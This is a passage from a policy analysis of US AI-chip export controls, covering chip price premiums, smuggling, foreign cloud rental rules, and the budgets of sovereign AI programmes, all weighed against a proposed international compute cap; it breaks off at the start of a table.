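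A second tier covers weaker chips. Export Compliance Daily gives the tier's limits as a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. The bureau added the tier because it considered chips below the 2022 limits still useful for training advanced AI.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Links (GB/s) | Licence for China under the 2022 rule | Licence for China under the 2023 rule |
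|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | yes | yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | no | yes |
| H100 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | yes | yes |
| H800 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 400 | no | yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | no | no (until April 2025) |

The H20 falls just below the second tier's limits, by 32 points on TPP and 0.3 on density. It keeps the H100's fast links and has faster memory, but does arithmetic only 15% as fast.

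The 2023 rule also restricted more buyers. The strictest controls now apply to 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and to Macau. They also apply to companies abroad that are headquartered in any of these places. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security defends the short notice it gave in 2022. It argues that six more months would have given Chinese buyers time to get key chipmaking tools and stockpile parts for supercomputers.

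### Limits on memory, tools and factories

Controls on finished chips do little if a state can make its own, so the bureau also restricts the equipment and help needed to make chips. The 2022 rule covered certain chipmaking machines and required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make the most advanced chips. The 2023 rules added more types of machine.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added controls on high-bandwidth memory, on more tools, and on foreign-made tools that depend on US technology. It also covers the software keys that unlock chip-design programs. The rule took effect on 2 December 2024, and exporters had to comply with most of it by the end of that month.

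Factories outside China were another weak point in the export controls. In October 2024, the research firm TechInsights found a die made by TSMC inside one of Huawei's Ascend AI chips, although the US had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out new checks for chip factories and packaging companies the following January.

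### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide and limited the number of chips each country could buy. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" US export rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The warning makes the chips riskier for buyers in any country that trades with the United States.

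In April 2025, the US government began to require a licence for H20 exports, and by the summer it had cleared sales again. Epoch AI estimates that H20 sales fell from $4.4 billion in the first quarter to $0.2 billion in the third and zero in the fourth.

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much faster H200 in return for a 25% payment to the government, according to JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January 2026. The bureau now considers applications one by one for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200, at 15,824 and 4,800, qualifies, and the B200, at about 36,000 and 8,000, doesn't. The exporter must certify several things:

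- Sales to China won't delay orders from US customers or take factory capacity from them.
- China and Macau will receive at most half as many units of the product as US customers have.
- The buyer will screen its own customers and keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely.
- An independent US laboratory will test samples from each shipment in the United States.

This opening applies only to buyers in China and Macau. The bureau still expects to refuse Iran, Russia and the other embargoed states. The volume limit could also tighten in practice. As US customers move to newer chips, their total purchases of H200s will stop growing, and so will the number China may buy.

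### How few H200s arrived

Chips were approved for sale quickly but delivered slowly. By 11 May 2026, the bureau had approved sales of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Tencent had approval for 150,000 and Alibaba for 75,000. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reported that none had arrived by May, and that the companies had held back after guidance from Beijing. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* reported that the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a congressional committee on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" so far.

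Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H100- and H200-generation chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* cites Reuters reports that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, while some 600,000 waited in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. At $26,000 each, 600,000 chips would cost $15.6 billion, more than six times the quarter's licensed sales, so either Nvidia hadn't yet counted most of them as sold or the 600,000 figure is too high.

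On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China. She gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

Two days later, a new rule took effect that limited remote access to foreign data centers and required licences for some chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule.

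### The premium on legal chips

Epoch AI rates the H20 at 0.32 of an H100's performance per dollar, which makes each operation 3.1 times as expensive. The rating implies a price of about $12,000 per chip. That is less than half the H100's price, but a buyer needs almost seven H20s to match one H100.

The premium is larger for a whole cluster than for the chips alone, because each H20 also needs a place in a server and a network connection, which cost about $14,000 per GPU in the reference case. If they cost the same for an H20, the hardware for a 90-day run of 10^24 FLOP costs $56 million instead of $13 million, or 4.4 times as much. However, the H20's fast memory would let it reach a higher share of its peak performance. At 55% utilization instead of 40%, the premium on the chip alone would fall from 3.1-fold to 2.3-fold.

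Some of the premium is Nvidia's profit. If memory, silicon and packaging cost about as much as in Epoch AI's estimate for the B200, an H20 costs perhaps $3,000 to $4,500 to make. Even if Nvidia sold it without profit at the middle of that range, the H20 would only match the H100's normal price per operation. Export thresholds limit a chip's speed and density but not its price, so sellers could cut the premium. They have little reason to, because Nvidia can't make enough chips to meet demand elsewhere.

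The H800 carried a much smaller premium because it kept its full arithmetic speed. DeepSeek needed a third more GPU-hours per operation to train V3 than the reference case assumes. Even if the H800's slower links caused all of that extra time, which is unlikely, the controls set DeepSeek back by only about nine months of hardware progress.

If Nvidia passes on the full 25% payment, that payment is the premium for buying H200s legally. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes the payment as an import duty that the government collects when the chips pass through the United States for inspection.

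### Domestic chips

The premium on a domestic chip depends on three ratios:

premium = (price / H100 price) × (H100 peak speed / peak speed) × (H100 utilization / utilization)

Chip prices are the least certain part of this added cost. Epoch AI includes Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C in its calculations but publishes their performance per dollar only as part of a group with other chips. It also warns that prices in restricted markets are especially uncertain.

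The evidence on training speed is better. Huawei reported in 2025 that it had trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a large mixture-of-experts model, on about 6,000 Ascend chips at 30% of their peak speed. DeepSeek averaged the same percentage on Nvidia's H800s. However, Huawei's engineers know Ascend chips better than any customer could, so an outside team would probably do worse at first.

If a domestic chip costs as much as an H100 and has three quarters of its peak speed, an operation on it at 30% utilization costs 1.8 times as much as on an H100 at 40%. At 20% utilization, which is typical of the newcomers described earlier, it costs 2.7 times as much. If the chip's price were twice the H100's, both ratios would double.

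Low production yields (the share of dies that work) reduce China's chip output much more than they raise the price of each chip. The two logic dies in a B200 cost about $900 when 60% of dies work. If only 20% worked, they would cost $2,700, and the extra $1,800 is small next to a selling price of $30,000 or more. But a factory with a 20% yield makes only a third as many chips from the same number of wafers as one with a 60% yield, and export controls stop Chinese factories from buying the machines to process more wafers.

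The export controls of December 2024 limit the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and the tools that Chinese companies, including China's own HBM makers, can buy. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a Chinese memory maker, can still buy some American goods that companies on the US trade blacklist can't. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, the Commerce Department held off on blacklisting CXMT, DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies in 2026 to avoid angering Beijing.

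Export limits on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) hinder training less than they hinder running models, because a training run uses so little of its chips' memory. Even a 90-day run of 10^27 FLOP would require a Chinese memory maker to produce only about 1% as much HBM as was sold worldwide in 2025.

### Unauthorized imports

Some restricted buyers get chips through smugglers, who charge more because of the risk. The markup varies a lot with enforcement, as the tripling of A100 server prices in China showed. These buyers also lose the warranty and the help of Nvidia's engineers. For a new team, the resulting low utilization could cost more than the markup.

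Even a large markup can be affordable for a small run. The 320 H100s for a 90-day run of 10^24 FLOP cost about $8.3 million as bare chips, or $25 million at three times the price. For larger runs, concealment is also a problem, since a shipment of 32,000 GPUs and the data center that uses them are harder to hide than those for 320.

### How long each premium delays a buyer

A restricted state that pays k times the normal price for a fixed run must wait ln k / ln(1 + g), the time the run takes to get k times cheaper, before it can buy the run at today's normal price. The table gives this delay for each route.

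| Route | Cost per operation (H100 at the normal price = 1) | Delay at 49% a year | Delay at 22% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 with a 25% charge | 1.25 | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |
| H800, if its links explain all of DeepSeek's lower speed | 1.3 | 0.7 years | 1.4 years |
| Smuggled H100 at a 50% markup (illustration) | 1.5 | 1.0 years | 2.0 years |
| Domestic chip at the H100's price (illustration) | 1.8–2.7 | 1.4–2.5 years | 2.9–4.9 years |
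| Smuggled H100 at three times the price (illustration) | 3.0 | 2.8 years | 5.5 years |
| H20, chip only | 3.1 | 2.9 years | 5.7 years |
| H20 with its servers and network | 4.4 | 3.7 years | 7.4 years |

The table understates the delay because its baseline is the H100, which unrestricted buyers had mostly moved on from by late 2025. The GB300 offered 2.3 times the H100's performance per dollar, and using it as the baseline adds about two years to every delay in the 49% column. An H20 costs 7.3 times as much per operation as a GB300, which is a delay of five years.

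The formula also assumes that the restricted buyer's chips improve as fast as everyone else's. If they improve more slowly, the premium grows each year. Suppose the GPUs for a 90-day run of 10^27 FLOP would cost an unrestricted buyer $13 billion today, and a developer can spend $1.3 billion. Without controls, and with chips improving by 49% a year, the developer waits 5.8 years. With a threefold premium and the same rate of improvement, it waits 8.5 years. If the premium is threefold now and the developer's chips improve by only 22% a year, it waits 17 years.

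Controls that slow a state's own chip industry could matter more in the long run than the price of the chips it can buy today. This supports the stricter rules on chipmaking tools in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

### Price at low ceilings, quantity at high ones

Epoch AI's spending estimates and the implied price suggest that Nvidia sold about 1.5 million H20s in all, with the combined computing speed of roughly 220,000 H100s. The table compares the 1.5 million with the number of H20s a 90-day run would take.

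| Ceiling (FLOP) | H20s needed | Price of the chips | Share of all H20s sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2,100 | $26 million | 0.1% |
| 10^25 | 21,000 | $260 million | 1.4% |
| 10^26 | 210,000 | $2.6 billion | 14% |
| 10^27 | 2.1 million | $26 billion | 140% |

At the lowest ceiling, export controls add too little to the cost to exclude any state that can find a seller. A training run of 10^27 FLOP would take more than four months even on a single cluster of every H20 ever sold.

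Between these extremes, a run can need so many chips that hardware failures become a problem. A 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP on H20s would need about 2,700 servers. At the failure rate Lablup measured in Korea, 13 of them would fail each day. A newcomer that lost 1.9 hours to each failure would make no progress. It would have to use a quarter as many chips for a year, and would still lose about a quarter of its time.

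In the reference case, the 10,000 H200s that several Chinese companies reportedly obtained would perform 10^24 FLOP in three days, 10^25 in 29 days, 10^26 in nine and a half months, and 10^27 in almost eight years. The 150,000 approved for Tencent would perform 10^27 FLOP in about six months, if they ever arrived.

Chinese developers have reached the lower compute ceilings despite export controls. DeepSeek-V3 took three times as much compute as the cap in the MIRI draft allows, on chips that Nvidia had slowed down to satisfy the first US rule. Huawei reported training Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion parameters, on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips. At six FLOP per parameter per token, that is about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. But this doesn't prove that China can make all the chips for such a run itself, since TSMC made the dies in some Ascend chips.

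### Whether the controls defeat themselves

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argues that limits on chip sales to China could give Huawei a protected market at home. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor chipmaking equipment. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* reports both positions. These positions matter for a compute cap because foreign sellers can't keep a state that makes its own chips from reaching the ceiling.

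Some evidence supports Huang's view. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese companies worked harder on their own chips after the 2022 bans, and that Huawei made significant progress with its 910C. US officials appear to have concluded that H200 sales could slow China's push for independence. The bureau acknowledged in its 2024 rule that China had responded to the controls by funding research, alternative factories and its own toolmakers.

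Chinese leaders had wanted an "independent and controllable" chip industry for decades before the export controls, as the Bureau of Industry and Security points out. When Washington allowed H200 sales to China, Chinese regulators considered letting companies import the chips only if they also bought domestic ones, according to Tom's Hardware. The controls probably sped up spending on domestic chips, but lifting them wouldn't bring back China's dependence on Nvidia, because the Chinese government now protects Huawei's market.

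Huang's argument also has little bearing on most restricted states. Iran, North Korea and Cuba have no chipmaker like Huawei to protect. For them, the cost of reaching a ceiling depends on whether China sells them Ascend chips, and the United States can't decide that alone. If China joined an agreement like the one Scher and colleagues propose, it would normally have to refuse such sales. If it stayed outside, it could sell other restricted states any chips it could spare, at whatever price it chose.

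## Renting compute from foreign clouds

A late entrant that can't buy advanced chips may still be able to rent them in another country. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 3,200 H100s for three months. Renting them costs $19 million at the reference rent, while buying them costs $130 million. Chinese companies rented chips abroad on a large scale until November 2026, when the United States began to require licences for it. Under a compute cap, one such rental could be enough for a state to train up to the ceiling, so an agreement's rules on renting could matter more than the price of chips.

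### What renting removes and what it leaves

A renter doesn't have to buy the machine, construct a building for it (another $32 million to $74 million for a site of this size) or wait for a grid connection. The cloud company replaces broken servers and maintains the network, which is part of the work that slowed the newcomers described earlier. The renter still has to adapt its training software to the machine and recover the training run after failures.

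Moving the data to a foreign cloud is easy. The Swiss team's 63 terabytes of training text would take 14 hours to send over a 10-gigabit connection. Under the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, 10^25 FLOP trains a model of about 290 billion parameters. Downloading that model over the same connection would take under eight minutes. Legal restrictions can be a bigger problem, since privacy law may forbid sending some records abroad.

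The contract is the hardest part because all the GPUs must be in one place, on a fast network, for the whole period. If the cloud company wants a quarter of the bill in advance, the deposit would be about $5 million. At 40% utilization the run takes the full three months, so two weeks of setup would add $2.9 million. At 20%, a team would finish only half the run and need a second reservation.

A minimum term could cost more than any of this. If the cloud company required a one-year contract, 3,200 H100s would cost about $66 million, even at the lower hourly price that Ornn's August figures imply for contracts of that length. A developer willing to train for a year could instead rent 790 GPUs for about $16 million, less than the three-month block would cost.

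### Whether 3,200 GPUs were available in late 2026

A newcomer would probably have failed to find a block of this size in the spring, but would have had a better chance in Asia by late November. According to a CNBC report cited in Leon's *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU*, sellers were looking for new buyers for thousands of B300s originally meant for data centers with Chinese customers. If a B300 is as fast as a B200 in 16-bit arithmetic, about 1,400 of them would finish the run in 90 days and cost $22 million at the late-November rent.

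But many of those chips weren't yet running in a data center, and Nvidia had told its partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Industry insiders quoted in Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* expected Chinese labs to struggle to find clusters in the United States or Europe big enough for training. An unrestricted customer could probably have found 3,200 H100s or their equivalent in December, but perhaps not for a rental as short as three months.

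### What US law covers

US export law long covered shipping chips but not using them remotely. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that a company providing computing capacity sends nothing to the user, so the service fell outside its rules. A 2023 rule restricted exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but it didn't mention rented computing. Renting therefore appeared to be legal, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026).

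The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if they know that it gives companies from China, the other embargoed countries or Macau access to more than 12 million TPP, the bureau's measure of computing speed. It takes 758 H100s to exceed that limit. The bureau decides each application individually, and the rule is broad in several ways:

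- Data centers that share work over a network count as one, so splitting a run among several sites probably wouldn't avoid the limit.
- An operator also needs a licence if it starts providing this much access on chips it already has.
- The rule covers companies that use rented chips to train or supply models for customers from these countries, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).
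- Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

The limit allows a lot of training at low ceilings. The table compares the limit with the 90-day runs in the reference case and shows how long each run would take on 757 H100s, the most the limit allows.

| Ceiling (FLOP) | H100s for a 90-day run | TPP compared with the limit | Time needed on 757 H100s |
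|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 320 | 0.4 times | 38 days |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 4.2 times | 1 year |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 42 times | 10 years |
| 10^27 | 320,000 | 420 times | 105 years |

Under this limit, a Chinese company could still rent enough compute for a run at MIRI's ceiling without anyone needing a licence, if no other restricted customer used much of the same data center. But it might not find a seller. Leon reports that suppliers of Nvidia chips have told smaller cloud companies they can't buy the chips if even a small share of the computing power goes to Chinese clients.

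The rule also doesn't cover data centers inside the United States, because chips installed there were never exported. WilmerHale's lawyers doubt that the bureau has the legal authority for the whole rule, because the bureau had asked Congress for a new law.

### The Remote Access Security Act and customer checks

That law is the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau regulate remote access directly, with licences and penalties. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a Senate version in December 2025. The think tank IAPS argues in its brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate text defines cloud services too narrowly.

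The Senate had not passed the bill by early December. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that several lawmakers wanted to attach it and related bills to the annual military bill. If the bills do not pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027, supporters will have to start again. The act would strengthen the legal basis for the bureau's authority over foreign clouds and might extend that authority to American ones.

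Lawmakers have been more cautious about making cloud companies identify their customers. The Cloud Security Act, introduced in June 2026, would only let them report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). The November rule puts more pressure on cloud companies through their suppliers. A chip seller has to obtain a foreign data center's customer checks, including information on who owns each customer. If the data center refuses, the bureau presumes that the seller knew about any prohibited use.

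### Rules in host countries

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister announced in November that data centers there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. These disclosures would help the government spot a large training cluster, but not identify its customers.

US rules constrain operators in host countries more tightly, though to different degrees:

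- **Malaysia and Singapore:** since November, advanced chips need a US licence to enter, unless the recipient has its headquarters or parent company in the United States.
- **Gulf states:** Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the November rule restored an older licence requirement for a group of countries that includes Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.
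- **Japan:** it is in neither group, so an operator there can usually import chips freely, but it is subject to the limit on renting to restricted customers.

The bureau has also said it may respond to countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions. A host government that wants American chips therefore has a strong reason to enforce US policy, even if its own law doesn't cover renting.

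### How Chinese companies rented abroad

One analyst estimated that overseas data centers supplied about 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies (The Straits Times, *Jensen Huang is back*). Many Chinese labs used Nvidia chips in Malaysia and Indonesia to train their main models. Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company, planned to buy Nvidia chips to serve ByteDance. US officials alleged that Moonshot AI used data centers in East Asia (NDTV Profit, *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*). After Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, a US agency began mapping how Chinese companies legally rent Nvidia chips abroad (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*).

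Whether all of this was lawful is now in dispute. The bureau says its 2023 rule has always required a licence when one Chinese company used more than half of a data center's computing power, and it wants companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Lawyers at Morrison Foerster say the bureau's claims about past arrangements are open to challenge.

The November rule disrupted Chinese developers within weeks. Z.ai fell behind schedule on its next main model, and Moonshot warned that the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*. A company that lost 30% of its computing power would need only about 1.4 times as long for the same work, whereas Moonshot's release interval could more than double. If its schedule depends mainly on compute, Moonshot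 was probably renting more than half of what it used.

Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.4 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027 and is considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers. But those suppliers can't make enough chips to meet demand.

### Renting under a compute cap

A compute cap would raise the same question about states outside the agreement. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, members wouldn't sell AI chips to these states. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, outsiders could still rent chips in member states, where inspectors would check that nobody broke the cap. If necessary, members could also ban outsiders from renting chips, or even from using members' AI models over the internet.

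If outsiders are allowed to rent chips, they can reach the ceiling almost as easily as members can. A 90-day run of 10^24 FLOP would cost an outsider $1.9 million in the reference case, and that cost would fall as rental prices fall. Outsiders couldn't legally exceed the ceiling on rented chips.

If members ban renting, an outsider needs its own chips and cannot legally buy them from members. The 320 H100s needed for the same run would cost about $25 million if smuggled at $78,000 each, three times the normal price of a bare chip. That is 13 times the rent, before servers and networking. Hardware progress of 49% a year would take more than six years to make up the difference, although the buyer would keep the chips. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take 320,000 H100s, far more than the outsider could plausibly smuggle. A ban on renting would therefore shut out nearly every outsider without a chip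 industry. If renting were allowed, any state with $1.9 billion could in principle reach the ceiling.

Supporters of renting can argue that it makes catching up easier to supervise. Export controls require officials to find out who a customer really is, and Chinese companies are already exploring ways to rent in the United States and Europe through local firms without obvious ties to China. Inspectors enforcing a compute cap mostly need to know how large a training run is, whoever ordered it. A renter also has no chips of its own to use for a secret run, and less reason to build a hidden cluster.

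The MIRI Technical Governance Team wants to use access to the coalition's computing clusters to persuade more states to join. That incentive would be weak if outsiders could rent the same chips on the same terms. Members could keep some of the incentive by letting outsiders rent chips for small training runs and for using finished models, but not for training near the ceiling.

The main objection to relying on rented chips is that the host state can end access at any time. The November rule took effect three days after the bureau released it, and suppliers cut off some cloud companies before the 90-day deadline for existing services. A government that had planned its AI programme around foreign clouds would have had little time to find an alternative. Many states would therefore want their own chips, which would be harder for inspectors to see. The Chinese companies' move to domestic suppliers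 suggests that cutting off renters speeds up this shift.

A fixed ceiling reduces this risk for the renter, because a developer needs only a single run at the ceiling instead of having to keep renting more chips to stay near the leaders. If the host ends access halfway through a run of 10^25 FLOP, the renter can finish elsewhere, provided it has been copying its checkpoints. Each checkpoint would be about 3.5 terabytes and take under an hour to send over a 10-gigabit connection. The bureau gave existing data centers 90 days, which is as long as the whole run takes in the reference case.

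The renter would still need chips to run the model, and more rented time if better algorithms made it worth training a new one. But the host can't take back a model that the renter has already downloaded. Members that want to keep outsiders below the ceiling would have to refuse the run before it starts. The approval step in the draft by Scher and colleagues would let them do this for runs above 10^22 FLOP.

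## Which states and firms could pay, and when

A start-up with $20 million to spend on one model can already afford a training run of 10^24 FLOP, and a national programme with $100 million can afford one of 10^25. The same programme could not afford a run of 10^27 FLOP until about 2036 if hardware keeps improving by 49% a year, or until almost 2100 if it improves by 6% a year. These estimates include the cost of experiments and staff as well as the final run. They assume that the whole budget goes to one model, whereas most public AI budgets also pay for much else.

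### What governments have announced

Many governments now fund their own AI programmes, but a few countries account for most of the money. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, tracks 184 such projects. The ten largest spenders account for about 90% of disclosed investment, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone for nearly two thirds. Other countries have rarely disclosed more than a few hundred million dollars each.

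These announcements can be converted into a number of training runs per year. In the reference case, 3,200 H100s perform 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, about a quarter of a year. If a programme spends a quarter of its machine time on such runs, it can do one a year for every 3,200 H100-equivalents it owns. The table applies this rule to eight cases from CNAS, Woodward and Rogoyski, and *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South*, which examines Brazil and Mexico. Where no chip count has been published, the table gives an upper limit, calculated as if the whole sum were spent on GPUs at $40,000 each.

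| Programme | Money | Hardware | Runs of 10^25 FLOP a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia | over $100 billion planned | 2,200 MW target, enough for about 1.1 million H100s | 340 |
| EU "gigafactories" | part of a €200 billion target | four or five sites with about 100,000 chips each | 31 per site |
| Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud, UAE | $3.54 billion | over 4,000 Blackwell GPUs (9,000 H100-equivalents) | 2.8 |
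| 1HealthAI, Spain | $97 million | at most 2,400 GPUs | 0.8 |
| A.X K1, South Korea | not disclosed | up to 1,536 H200s | 0.5 |
| Mexico, spending limit assumed in the study | $52 million | at most 1,300 GPUs | 0.4 |
| Adastra2, France | $26 million | 112 AMD chips, counted as H100s | 0.04 |
| University of Cape Town, South Africa | $4.2 million | at most 105 GPUs | 0.03 |

The first two rows are plans, and Adastra2 is part of a larger French supercomputer. Switzerland already has a machine, Alps, on the scale of Abu Dhabi's. By the same rule, its 10,752 GPUs could do 3.4 runs a year, or 1.8 at the speed the Apertus team achieved.

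### Why announced sums overstate training budgets

CNAS warns that its totals mix money at different stages, from stated intentions and roadmaps to signed contracts and money already spent. Some sums also cover more than one country or project. For example, the UAE's reported $148 billion since early 2024 includes investment abroad, and the Cape Town grant is part of a $78 million partnership, almost 19 times what the university received for its machine.

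Hardware may be a small part of a programme's budget. Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion comes to about $885,000 for each of its 4,000 confirmed GPUs, while a GB200 costs about $46,500 with its share of the rack. Unless the site has far more GPUs, this hardware accounts for only about 5% of the money. The rest probably pays for cloud services, software and integration for the emirate's government, which wants to use AI in its administration.

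The machines also have many other users. Cape Town expects about 100 users in the first year and 300 by the third. The Spanish programme covers health, farming and environmental research and offers companies free support. Assuming that a quarter of machine time goes to large training runs is therefore generous for most of these sites.

CNAS (2026) reports that most countries consider it unrealistic to build a competitive model from scratch. They usually adapt an existing model with public weights, often one of Meta's Llama models. Still, CNAS counted 21 projects in June 2026 that train smaller models from scratch, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024.

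South Korea's A.X K1 shows what such a project costs. SK Telecom led the project with government grants and trained the model on about ten trillion tokens, with 33 billion parameters active for each token. At six FLOP per parameter per token, that is about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The run took 73 days on 1,024 to 1,536 H200s, so each GPU averaged 20% to 31% of its 16-bit peak, which is typical of newer teams. Renting H100s for the same number of hours would cost $5 million to $7 million. But SK Telecom bought its own GPUs, and 1,536 H200s at $40,000 each would cost about $61 million.

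### The Brazil and Mexico study

*The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* works out what a middle-income country would have to buy to train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The researchers consider such a model good enough for public services, education and legal work in local languages, though not for competing with the leading models. They compare H100s with older A100s, and 90-day runs with 150-day runs.

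Their formula for the number of GPUs is

GPUs = total FLOP / (training time in seconds × peak speed × 0.552)

The cost estimates use peak speeds of 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 8-bit precision for the H100 and 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision for the A100. They use prices of $33,000 per H100 and $12,000 per A100, plus 30% for the rest of the servers. Unlike Mexico, Brazil also charges a 16% import duty. The total cost is $8 million to $14 million with H100s and $19 million to $32 million with A100s. Electricity adds at most $360,000.

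Some of these results don't follow from the stated assumptions. The text gives about 350 H100s for the 150-day run, but the formula gives 350 for 90 days and 210 for 150. The published costs match adding 20% for servers and no import duty. They are slightly lower for Brazil than for Mexico, although according to the text the duty adds several million dollars to the cost of large projects in Brazil. The next table recalculates the hardware costs from the stated assumptions.

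| Scenario | GPUs | Published hardware cost | Mexico, recalculated | Brazil, recalculated | Power load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 90 days | 350 | $13.8 million | $15.0 million | $17.4 million | 0.41 MW |
| H100, 150 days | 210 | $8.3 million | $9.0 million | $10.4 million | 0.25 MW |
| A100, 90 days | 2,240 | $32.3 million | $34.9 million | $40.5 million | 1.5 MW |
| A100, 150 days | 1,340 | $19.3 million | $21.0 million | $24.3 million | 0.91 MW |

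The researchers test each scenario against three limits. The first is a budget of $52 million, which they took from the first-year investment in a Mexican internet-access programme. The second is power, limited to 1 MW without grid upgrades and 10 MW without a substation. The third is an export limit of 50,000 GPUs per country.

All four scenarios stay within the budget, power and export limits, even with the corrected costs. Only the 90-day run on A100s exceeds the lower power limit of 1 MW, and extending it to 150 days brings it below that limit. This supports the researchers' main recommendation that governments with few or old chips should accept longer training runs.

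The assumed utilization matters far more than the errors in the cost table. A 90-day run at 40% utilization needs 970 H100s, which would cost $42 million in Mexico and $48 million in Brazil, just inside the budget, and would draw a little over 1 MW. At 20%, which is closer to what newcomers achieve, the costs would be $83 million and $97 million. Extending the run at 20% to 150 days would lower them to $50 million and $58 million, so Brazil would still exceed the budget.

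The study also leaves out staff, data, experiments and the building. Its conclusion that export controls aren't the bottleneck now looks weaker for Brazil, because the November 2026 rule made it one of the countries that need US licences for some advanced chips.

The model would be illegal under the draft by Scher and colleagues but legal under a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP.

### Why researchers disagree about middle powers

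Woodward and Rogoyski reach a much gloomier conclusion than the Brazil and Mexico study. They argue that training leading models is out of reach for states that start with little capability. Such a programme would cost billions of dollars, need power on the scale of a gigawatt and depend on researchers whom the state doesn't have and can't hire in sufficient numbers. They recommend cheaper goals:

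- adapting public models to national languages, for single-digit millions of dollars per model
- building data centers to run existing models, for tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions
- training specialists and testing models, for tens of millions a year

The two papers disagree mostly because the Brazil and Mexico study examines the cost of a fixed model, while Woodward and Rogoyski examine the cost of keeping up with the leaders. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Epoch AI's finding that the cost of the largest final training runs has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020, but they accept that a determined state could always reproduce the previous year's best model.

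A compute cap would remove much of the reason for their pessimism, because a state would no longer have to keep raising its budget to match the leaders. Their point about skilled people would still hold, since a cap wouldn't give a state more researchers.

### How many developers have done it

The number of firms that can pay has grown quickly. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, counted the models above several compute levels in Epoch AI's database of notable models and forecast the totals up to 2028. The database mainly includes models that are widely used or cited, set records or cost over $1 million to train. The table gives running totals, with median forecasts in the last two rows.

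| End of year | Above 10^24 FLOP | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
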